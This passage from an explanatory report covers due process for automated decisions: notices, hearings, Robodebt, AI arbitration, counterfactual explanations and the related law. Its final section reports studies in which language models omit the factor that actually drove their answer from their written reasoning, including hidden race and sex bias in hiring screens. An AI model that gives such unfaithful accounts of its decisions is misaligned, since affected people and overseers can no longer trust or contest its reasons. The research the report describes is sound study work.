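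Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, so a court may still reduce or cancel it. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's response that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding. It said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

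That number matters to whether the fine is proportionate, but it covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, leaving out the fraud suspensions. The authority hasn't published a total. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. Rijo calculates that the fine is about 1.85 percent of that, against a legal maximum of 4 percent. The published figures don't show how much of the fine was for poor notice. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, in a case that began with the same complaint.

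Better notice wouldn't have made the automatic deactivations lawful, since the authority's main objection was that no human had looked at them, but it could have helped drivers sooner. A driver who knows that software has flagged a trip as a detour can point out that the road was closed. The French drivers needed help from a digital rights group, PersonalData.io, to seek data about how the software had treated them, and the fine came six years after their complaint. Uber has since ended the practices.

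Many fraud accusations could fall outside Colorado's new law. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", and a state agency or company could argue that this covers software like MiDAS. Another provision removes the duty to disclose information that would compromise legally required fraud controls. Agencies have good reason to keep detection methods secret, because people could use them to avoid getting caught, but an agency can tell a claimant which weeks and wages it is questioning without revealing how it chose her file.

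### Measuring whether notice works

Organisations often count the notices they send. Colorado's August draft would treat notification as complete when a company mails or emails the disclosure to the person's last known address, or delivers it through a messaging portal. It would also require companies to use two methods if they have them. That would have helped people with abandoned MiDAS accounts, but it wouldn't prove that anyone read either message.

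A better test is to follow people who were wrongly refused, because someone rightly refused may have no reason to respond. For example, auditors could identify 1,000 wrongful refusals and trace what happened to the notices.

| Stage | What to count | Share continuing | People remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Messages reaching a current address or an account in use | 90% | 900 |
| Opened | People who open the message | 60% | 540 |
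| Understood | People who can state the decision, the reason, the deadline and how to respond | 50% | 270 |
| Acted in time | People who ask for correction or review before the deadline | 40% | 108 |

The office could truthfully report that it delivered 90 percent of its notices, even though only about 11 percent of the people with good cases acted on them in time. The office can also use the breakdown to decide where to spend money. With everything else unchanged, reminders that raised the opening rate to 80 percent would result in 144 people acting in time, while a clearer letter that raised understanding to 80 percent would result in about 173.

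The office needs separate evidence for each stage. Returned post reveals some failed deliveries, but a new tenant may throw the letter away instead of returning it. Email tracking can overstate how many people open a message, because some mail programs load tracking images automatically. To measure understanding, the office can ask a sample of recipients what the letter means and what they would do next. It should also compare results by language, disability and internet access, to find any group that almost never replies in time.

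### Whether people simply ignore notices

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that lawmakers keep requiring disclosures that people don't read or can't use. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 percent missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child. Most job applicants would probably also miss a long notice about automated decisions if it were placed among the other terms of an application.

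This is strong evidence against relying on notices that people see when signing up for something. It is weaker evidence against a public register, which can work if a few journalists or lawyers read it, and against a letter about a benefit someone has just lost. Experiments also suggest that notice alone does little to increase perceived legitimacy, but a letter that helps someone get a wrongful refusal corrected is useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's opinion of the office.

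People can also respond to a second notice after ignoring the first. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the US tax authority on an experiment involving 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier letter. About 14 percent of those who got another letter much like the first responded. A simpler version raised that to about 23 percent. In New York, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that a clearer summons form reduced missed court dates by 13 percent and text reminders by 21 percent.

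So the objection supports fewer and shorter notices before a decision, and more effort on the notices sent after a loss. But even in the tax experiment, most people didn't respond to the simpler letter. An agency that accuses people first and relies on them to correct its mistakes will therefore punish many who are innocent. Before it accused the woman in the wage-spreading example, Michigan could have asked the employer which weeks she had worked.

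## Hearing the affected person before the decision

Michigan could have got the dates from employers, but often only the affected person knows the fact that matters. A hearing, whether in person, in writing or online, gives that person a chance to supply it.

### What a hearing can change

Suppose a benefits office cuts a man's payments because its records show that he missed an appointment with an employment adviser. He might reply that he attended, but the adviser logged the visit under someone else's name. If so, the office needs to correct its record. Or he might say that he looks after his mother full time, and that the regulations exempt carers from these appointments. In that case the record is accurate, but the office has applied the wrong rule.

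He might also concede both points and explain that he was in an ambulance with his mother at the time. He is then asking for an exception, which he can get only if someone has the power to grant it.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered this kind of plea in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). The board had dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, for writing on his job application that he had no felony convictions. He had a felony conviction for grand larceny but said he had thought it was a misdemeanour. The Court observed that even when the facts are clear, dismissal may not be the right response, and that an employee's best chance of persuading the employer usually comes before the dismissal takes effect.

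### Facts the model has no field for

A typical scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs. Suppose a lender uses a very simple one:

score = 700 − 40 × (missed payments in the past two years)

A lender approves anyone who scores at least 620. A woman with three missed payments on her record scores 580, so the lender refuses her. If another customer with the same name missed one of those payments, the lender can correct her record to show two. Her score then rises to 620 and she gets the loan.

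Now suppose all three missed payments are hers, but she missed them because her employer's payroll system broke down. The employer has since paid her in full and confirms this in a letter. The letter can't affect her score, because the formula has no input for the reason behind a missed payment. Real models have many more inputs, but they still give two people with the same values the same score, however different their circumstances.

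Adding a field for payroll failures wouldn't help much, since few past borrowers had experienced one and the model would have little data to learn from. A sympathetic employee could enter zero missed payments, but that would put a false statement in the applicant's file.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described a similar problem in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Meehl still favoured formulas in general, and later research supports the worry that people make exceptions too often. A lender could fairly say that almost everyone who misses a payment has an explanation. The lender therefore has good reason to ask for evidence, but should still consider the employer's letter.

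The cheapest remedy is to show applicants their recorded data and let them correct it before the system scores them. This would deal with the namesake's missed payment but not the payroll failure. For that, the lender needs to accept written explanations and documents and pass them to an employee who can override the score. If 800 of 10,000 applicants send something and each submission takes twenty minutes to read, the lender needs about 267 hours, or seven weeks of one employee's time. A language model could read the submissions faster, but someone would still have to decide how much a payroll failure should count.

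A lender can also require its system to refer unusual cases to a person, but recognising them is hard. Software can flag an application whose values differ greatly from those in the training data, but this woman's values are ordinary, and only her letter shows that her case is unusual. The duty to refer should therefore also apply when an applicant documents a relevant fact that the model doesn't use.

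Some systems already have a category for doubtful cases. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to assess the legal merits of cases, labels each one "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" or "inconclusive" (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025, *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*). The "inconclusive" label would be a natural trigger for a referral.

### Before or after the decision takes effect

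Some decisions can't wait for a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court let city officials seize poultry they believed was rotten without hearing the owner first, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards. A bank that freezes a card on suspicion of theft has a similar reason to act first, and the freeze does little harm if the customer can reach someone at the bank the same day.

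Benefits are a harder case because paying people until their hearings, as *Goldberg* required for welfare, can be expensive. Suppose an agency plans to stop payments of $300 a week to 1,000 people, is wrong about 100 of them, and needs six weeks to arrange hearings. If it keeps paying everyone, it gives $1.62 million to ineligible people and may never get it back. If it stops paying first, 100 eligible people each go without $1,800, or $180,000 in total, until they win back pay.

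The agency would therefore spend nine dollars to prevent each dollar of wrongful withholding. That may still be worthwhile, since a family without savings can lose its home over $1,800. But holding the hearings within two weeks would cut both sums by two-thirds, so an agency may do more good by speeding up its hearings than by arguing about whether to hold them before or after the decision.

In *Loudermill*, the Court compromised by requiring the employer to tell Loudermill the charge, explain the evidence and let him respond, in person or in writing, before dismissing him. The full hearing could come later. A short conversation before the dismissal might have taken an afternoon, whereas the full hearing took about nine months.

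An agency has much less reason to act before hearing the person when the debt is old. It isn't paying anything out while it waits, and a five-year-old debt is unlikely to become much harder to collect in another month. Australia's government nonetheless made hundreds of thousands of people disprove old debts that it had never properly established.

### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. The department had made such comparisons for years, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, get pay details from the employer.

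Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year in this way. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about fourteen times as many for each year, with as little staff involvement as possible. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), quotes these figures from the overview of the later Royal Commission's report.

If a recipient didn't explain the mismatch, the software used income averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the basic calculation, which spread a year's income evenly over its 26 fortnights, much as MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages over its weeks. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Suppose the full benefit was A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every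 dollar she earned above A$100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the first 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$600 | A$150 |
| Overpayment in each of those fortnights | A$0 | A$450 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

With the scheme's usual 10 percent penalty, she would owe A$6,435, although she had reported everything correctly. Averaging also understated her earnings while she was working, but she got no credit for that because she hadn't claimed benefits then.

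The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Averaging would have been harmless for people with steady pay, but few recipients had it. In an article for The Conversation, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford reported that, depending on the benefit, from under 3 percent to 10 percent of recipients with earnings had a stable income over a year.

The department gave people a chance to respond before it raised a debt, and officials defended the scheme on that ground. But recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, even though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have obtained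 the records itself, because it had the power to compel their production.

Responding could also backfire. The first letter told people to go online and confirm their income. The woman in the example might have seen A$26,000, recognised it as her true annual income and confirmed it. The software would then have averaged it. Nobody warned recipients about this, and officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

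In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact, so officials had reason to expect averaging in most cases. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. In all, the government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people, or A$4,000 each on average, according to *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

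Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet mentioned neither the warning nor the averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after heavy press criticism, but concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law.

The courts played no decisive role until 2019. The government had taken Deanna Amato's tax refund to recover a debt of about A$2,750, and she sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. When the department finally checked her actual pay, it found she had been overpaid A$1.48. The Solicitor-General advised in September that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and the government conceded the case in November. The Federal Court declared by consent that the demand for payment was invalid, because averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

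That month the government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it reduced the averaged debts to zero, promised refunds and settled a class action for A$112 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, published its *Report* in July 2023. The *Report* called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted that day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It recommended, among other things, that the benefits agency should not pursue a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it to. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

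The inquiry's evidence also helped the class action members reopen their settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman.

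### Whether a language model can hold a hearing

A language model could have asked Robodebt's recipients in which fortnights they had earned the money. It could have interviewed thousands of people at once, at any hour and in languages other than English, and rephrased the question for anyone who misunderstood it. An interviewer that asks follow-up questions largely meets the objections in *Goldberg* to written submissions. People may also accept being interviewed this way, since hearings before hypothetical AI judges raised fairness ratings in the experiments described earlier.

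However, the interview is useless if the software averages the income anyway. The man in the ambulance needs someone who can excuse him. An agency could program a model to grant exceptions, but statutes generally give that discretion to officials, who can be questioned in court or lose their jobs for how they use it. And if claimants found a story that always persuaded the model, thousands could copy it, while one gullible official affects only her own caseload.

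Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, doubt that language models can find facts reliably. They argue that training on legal texts doesn't help a model work out whether someone was in a particular place at a particular time. They didn't test any models, and a human official with only a file to go on would also struggle. Their warning about the burden of proof is more persuasive. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is weak, and a system that gets it wrong can wrong people even if it reads every document perfectly. Robodebt wronged people in this way using simple arithmetic.

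A more cautious design lets the model gather evidence and leaves the decision to an official. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed subordinates to take and sift the evidence as long as the decision-maker actually considered it. By that standard, a model may question the claimant, but the official must study her answers and not just the model's recommendation.

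Courts have mostly used AI to assist judges. The District Court of Rotterdam, for example, has run a pilot in which a language model helps judges write criminal verdicts.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of private dispute resolution, went further in November 2025 with its AI Arbitrator. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards, the binding decisions that end an arbitration. It handles two-party construction disputes that rely on documents alone, without live witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it. The AAA trained it on its past construction awards.

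The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and check the tool's summaries of them.
2. The tool produces an account of the case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on it.
3. It analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the list of issues and give feedback on the analysis.
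4. It drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

Letting the parties correct the summaries is a safeguard that ordinary arbitration often lacks. But the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. If the tool summarizes a contractor's argument correctly but wrongly treats it as unimportant, the contractor has to rely on the human arbitrator to notice the mistake.

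The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) figures for the speed and savings of its AI arbitrator are best read as projections. The AAA advertises decisions 20 to 25 percent faster and savings of at least 35 percent. It now calls these figures "early results", but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published before the launch, attributed the same figures to "early testing". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA also told reporters that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would be a cut of 40 to 50 percent, about twice the advertised figure.

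Even good results would be weak evidence about benefits hearings. A construction firm that distrusts the tool can insist on ordinary arbitration, and it probably has a lawyer to check the summaries, but a benefits claimant may have no alternative to the tool and no lawyer.

In 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award in a dispute between an association of care providers and a public health body (Sookman, 2026). The court found that every legal authority the arbitrator had relied on was non-existent. It inferred that he had handed his task to an AI system without checking the result, which breached the principle that whoever decides must hear the parties. It told the parties to choose a new arbitrator, but added that minor use of AI, or a false citation on a less important point, might not justify annulment. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the decision appears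 to be the first in which a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

A losing party in the United States might have less success. Federal law gives courts few grounds for overturning an arbitration award, and the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that an invented citation alone probably wouldn't be enough. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case, but a federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

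California has since barred arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, under a law signed on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, predicted that an earlier draft would make the AAA's tool "virtually unusable" in the state.

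The AAA can answer that its human arbitrators make every decision, but its tool analyses the key issues before they do, and a court could reasonably regard that analysis as part of deciding the case. Horton thinks that federal arbitration law might override a complete state ban on AI in arbitration, so the AAA may have a second defence.

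## Giving reasons that can be checked

A claimant who tells a hearing officer everything that matters and still loses needs reasons so that she can decide whether to accept the result, change something and reapply, or appeal. How much the reasons help depends on what the organisation explains.

Take a lender with a very simple formula:

score = 300 + 4 × (income in thousands of dollars) − 2 × (debt ratio in percent)

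A lender requires a score of at least 400 for a loan. Its file on one applicant shows an income of $35,000 and a debt ratio of 45 percent, meaning that 45 percent of her income goes on debt payments. She scores 300 + 140 − 90 = 350, so the lender refuses her.

| What the lender explains | Example | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works in general | "We score income and debt ratio, and a higher income helps." | Plan ahead, or object to a factor the lender shouldn't use |
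| What produced her score | "Your debt ratio cost you 90 points." | Work out what to change before she reapplies |
| Why the lending rule justifies refusing her | "We lend only at 400 or above. Our file shows an income of $35,000 and a debt ratio of 45 percent, which gives 350." | Dispute the recorded facts, the arithmetic or the use of the rule in her case |

An accurate explanation of the score can show that the refusal was unjustified. If a lender wrote that an applicant's religion had lowered her score by 60 points, it would be explaining the score correctly and admitting to illegal discrimination.

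### Feature attribution and the smallest change

Real models are usually too complicated to explain by printing the formula. Feature attribution instead estimates how much each input contributed to a particular output. One popular method, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For this lender, LIME would recover the weights 4 and −2. For a complicated model, LIME's weights only approximate how the model treats people similar to the applicant.

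Weights alone don't show which factor counted most against her, because that depends on whom she is compared with. Suppose applicants who only just pass typically earn $45,000 and have a debt ratio of 40 percent. Compared with them, she loses 40 points on income and 10 on debt. But if the average applicant earns $40,000 and has a debt ratio of 25 percent, she loses 20 points on income and 40 on debt compared with that applicant. The lender could truthfully name either factor as the main reason.

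A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem by describing a change that would have led to approval. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the method in 2017. If *x* is the applicant's recorded data, *x*′ an altered version and *f* the scoring model, the software looks for the *x*′ that solves

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≥ 400.

In practice, the software often minimises a single quantity instead:

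λ × (*f*(*x*′) − 400)² + distance(*x*, *x*′).

The first term penalises missing the target score and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ until the altered applicant scores close enough to 400. It needs only the model's outputs, so the lender doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

The woman could gain the missing 50 points by earning $12,500 more or by lowering her debt ratio by 25 points. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender measures distance. If $1,000 of income counts the same as one point of debt ratio, the income change is smaller, at 12.5 compared with 25. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by $8,000 and debt ratios by 20 points, the income change is about 1.56 and the debt change is 1.25, so the software would show her the debt change.

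The advice can also be wrong about what she needs to do. The calculation treats income and debt ratio as independent, but a raise would also lower her debt ratio. If her debt payments stayed at $15,750 a year, she would reach 400 with a raise of about $8,200, not $12,500. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues therefore argued in 2021 that software should look for the easiest action and work out its effects on all the inputs.

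### A true explanation of a wrong refusal

Suppose the woman's real debt ratio is 20 percent, and the lender recorded 45 because its file included a car loan she had already repaid. With the correct figure she scores 400, so she qualified from the start. The advice "Lower your debt ratio by 25 points" is still accurate for the model and the data in the file. If she follows it, she may spend a year paying off debts unnecessarily.

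An applicant who knew her ratio was 20 might notice the mistake, because a ratio of 20 can't fall by 25 points. But many people have never calculated their ratio, and if the lender had instead told her to earn $12,500 more, nothing in that advice would have pointed to the mistake. To find it reliably, she needs to see the recorded ratio of 45, and preferably the list of debts used to calculate it.

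Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. They too would let the applicant check her recorded data, which is easier than generating counterfactuals in the hope that one will expose the error.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

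In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that standard explanations can't establish that a lender was wrong to refuse a loan, even when people combine them with common sense. They accept the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay, and the level of risk it has chosen. On those terms, a refusal can be wrong because the applicant would in fact have repaid, or because her chance of repaying, given her true income and debts, is above the lender's threshold.

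Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that a man who was refused a loan would have got it if he had earned $100 more. Most people would expect two applicants this similar to get the same answer. If they are right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the one who earns more.

LIME gives even weaker evidence. An applicant might learn that asking for a larger loan would have raised his estimated chance of repaying, which seems absurd. This suggests that the model is probably inaccurate for someone like him. But the error may be small, or may be in the estimate for a slightly different applicant, and his own chance of repaying may still be well below the threshold.

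This argument favors explanations by assuming that the common-sense expectation is correct, which it often isn't. A lender can reasonably refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, who can legally sign the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave discrimination and objections to the lender's aims out of the argument.

They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. One is proof that the recorded data are wrong and that correcting them would change the result, as with the repaid car loan. This is convincing as long as the lender trusts its own model. Another is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as the employer's letter about a payroll failure. They prove that extra evidence can't increase the expected number of errors. However, the proof assumes that the lender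 makes the best possible prediction both with and without that evidence, which is unrealistic for something as rare as a payroll failure.

The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. A developer can train 100 models on the same data that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. These models may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. If 60 would refuse the woman and 40 would approve her, then at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. Her result therefore depended partly on luck, which is a good reason to have someone look at her case. It is a weak reason to reverse the decision outright, because the 60 could still be right.

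The best reply to this pessimism comes from Huang and Grote, who distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. An explanation can often justify a review even when it can't justify overturning the decision. Sometimes it is nearly enough to do both. If an explanation shows that an applicant would have got an interview had only her race been different, she has grounds to demand that the employer revoke the rejection, whether or not the model predicted her performance correctly.

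An explanation can also show people what evidence to look for. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets can be low in iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that can leave patients with too much iron. Without the explanation, he might not have thought to mention the disorder. But thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so he would need a doctor to say whether it helps his case, which fits their wider point that people often need expert help to use an explanation.

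It also matters who chooses the explanation. A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, so an employer that wants to avoid a dispute can mention a missing internship and leave out race. Checking thoroughly for discrimination takes many comparisons, because a model might reject a black woman, still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, and accept her if both were. Five protected characteristics with one alternative each produce 31 combinations to check. Huang and Grote suggest letting people choose a limited number of questions to put to the model, with help from a caseworker.

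The two papers agree more than they seem to. Neither treats a single counterfactual chosen by the lender as enough, and both say applicants should see their recorded data.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The main European judgment on explanations is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. When she asked how the bureau had reached that result, it told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

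An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau had to explain itself properly, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling. Another court then appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her data, the formula, the value the bureau had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to disclose a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check this information.

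The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. If the Austrian court confirmed that the score the bureau gave CK differed from the one that led to her being refused the contract, the bureau also had to explain the difference.

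A counterfactual alone wouldn't tell the woman with the repaid car loan enough. But the CJEU pointed out that the GDPR also gives people a separate right to see their personal data and check its accuracy. Together the two rights give her what she needs, provided she knows to ask for both. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and suggest that the GDPR arguably entitles her to know how much equally good models disagree about her, though the judgment doesn't require this.

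The bureau had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The ruling is a sensible compromise because someone independent can check the bureau's account even if CK can't, but it gives the authorities more work. Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* predicts further disputes about when and how companies must consult them.

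### American credit notices

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations have required American lenders that refuse credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender can't just write that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulations advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also lets lenders pick the reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, so the lender in the example could lawfully give the woman either "income" or "debt" as the main reason.

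The regulators' sample form includes the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be accurate here but no more useful than the counterfactual, since the lender doesn't have to disclose the 45. If the lender relied on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. She would then probably find the car loan. But if the report was correct and the lender had miscalculated the ratio, she would find nothing wrong in the report.

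### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act works yet

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only when a decision was solely automated or the decision-maker relied heavily on an automated score. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a broader right, which can apply even if a human made the final decision. Under Article 86, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that these harm her health, safety or fundamental rights.

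It is doubtful that anyone can use this right today. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It didn't amend or postpone Article 86, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant could answer that Annex III is already published and lists credit scoring, and that legislators could have delayed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

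The amended Article 111 probably settles the matter in the bank's favour. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly after that date. "Operators" include organisations that only use a system. Every credit-scoring system now in use was on the market before December 2027, so on the natural reading no bank using one yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. A bank could keep using an unchanged system after that date without owing one. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

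Article 86 is in force but probably can't help anyone for another year, and even then it may cover only decisions made using new or redesigned systems. Until then, a rejected applicant in Europe has to rely on the GDPR.

### Secret scores in American courts

Courts in two American cases considered whether the government can rely on a score that the affected person can't check. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk-assessment tool COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge referred to the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret.

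The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information fed into COMPAS, which came from his answers and public records, and that the judge had other reasons for the same sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings about the tool's limits, including its secret method and the questions some studies had raised about its treatment of minority offenders.

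The following year, a federal judge in Texas reached a different result in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test scores, and could dismiss teachers who scored badly. The teachers couldn't get the data and code they needed to recalculate their scores. The district also admitted that it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that would mean rerunning the analysis and might change everyone else's.

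The judge held that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. He accepted that the company might be entitled to keep its secrets, but in that case the district might have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. The ruling therefore shows that the claim was serious, but it isn't a final judgment that the district broke the law.

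The cases are partly compatible, because Loomis could see his inputs and the judge could justify the sentence without COMPAS, while a Houston teacher could lose her job over a number she had no way to check. But the Wisconsin court put too much weight on access to inputs. In 2017 the law professor Rebecca Wexler reported that the parole board in New York had turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record, after he received a poor COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers on his form but couldn't show how much it mattered, because the weights were secret. Similarly, the woman in the loan example could prove that her ratio was 20, but without the formula or a recalculated score she couldn't prove that she qualified.

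The Texas judge's remedy is the better one for public bodies. A government that wants to punish people based on a score can buy software that allows the score to be checked, or let an independent expert check it in confidence.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent explanation of its recommendation. The explanation is faithful if it describes what led to the recommendation. Researchers test this by changing part of the input, seeing whether the recommendation changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions the part they changed.

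In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Both models are now old, and a planted hint isn't much like a benefits claim, but the result shows that a model can omit the decisive factor from an otherwise plausible explanation.

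Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) varied the race and sex of job applicants and had language models screen them. When the researchers added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. A rejected white man would have read an explanation based on his qualifications, which could have been accurate in every detail even if his race or sex had affected the decision.

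Models are also poor at producing counterfactuals about their own predictions. In 2025, Harry Mayne and colleagues asked several models to make a prediction from data about a person and then describe a change to the data that would have reversed it. The models usually proposed changes that worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they usually proposed one too small to alter their prediction. An applicant who followed such advice might be refused again.

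More recent evidence is more favorable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) tested whether explanations from 18 models helped an observer predict how each model would answer an altered version of a question. The explanations helped considerably, so they contain information about how the models decide, but between 5 and 15 percent were seriously misleading. If that rate held for an office sending 10,000 refusals, 500 to 1,500 people would get a seriously misleading explanation and have no way to tell.

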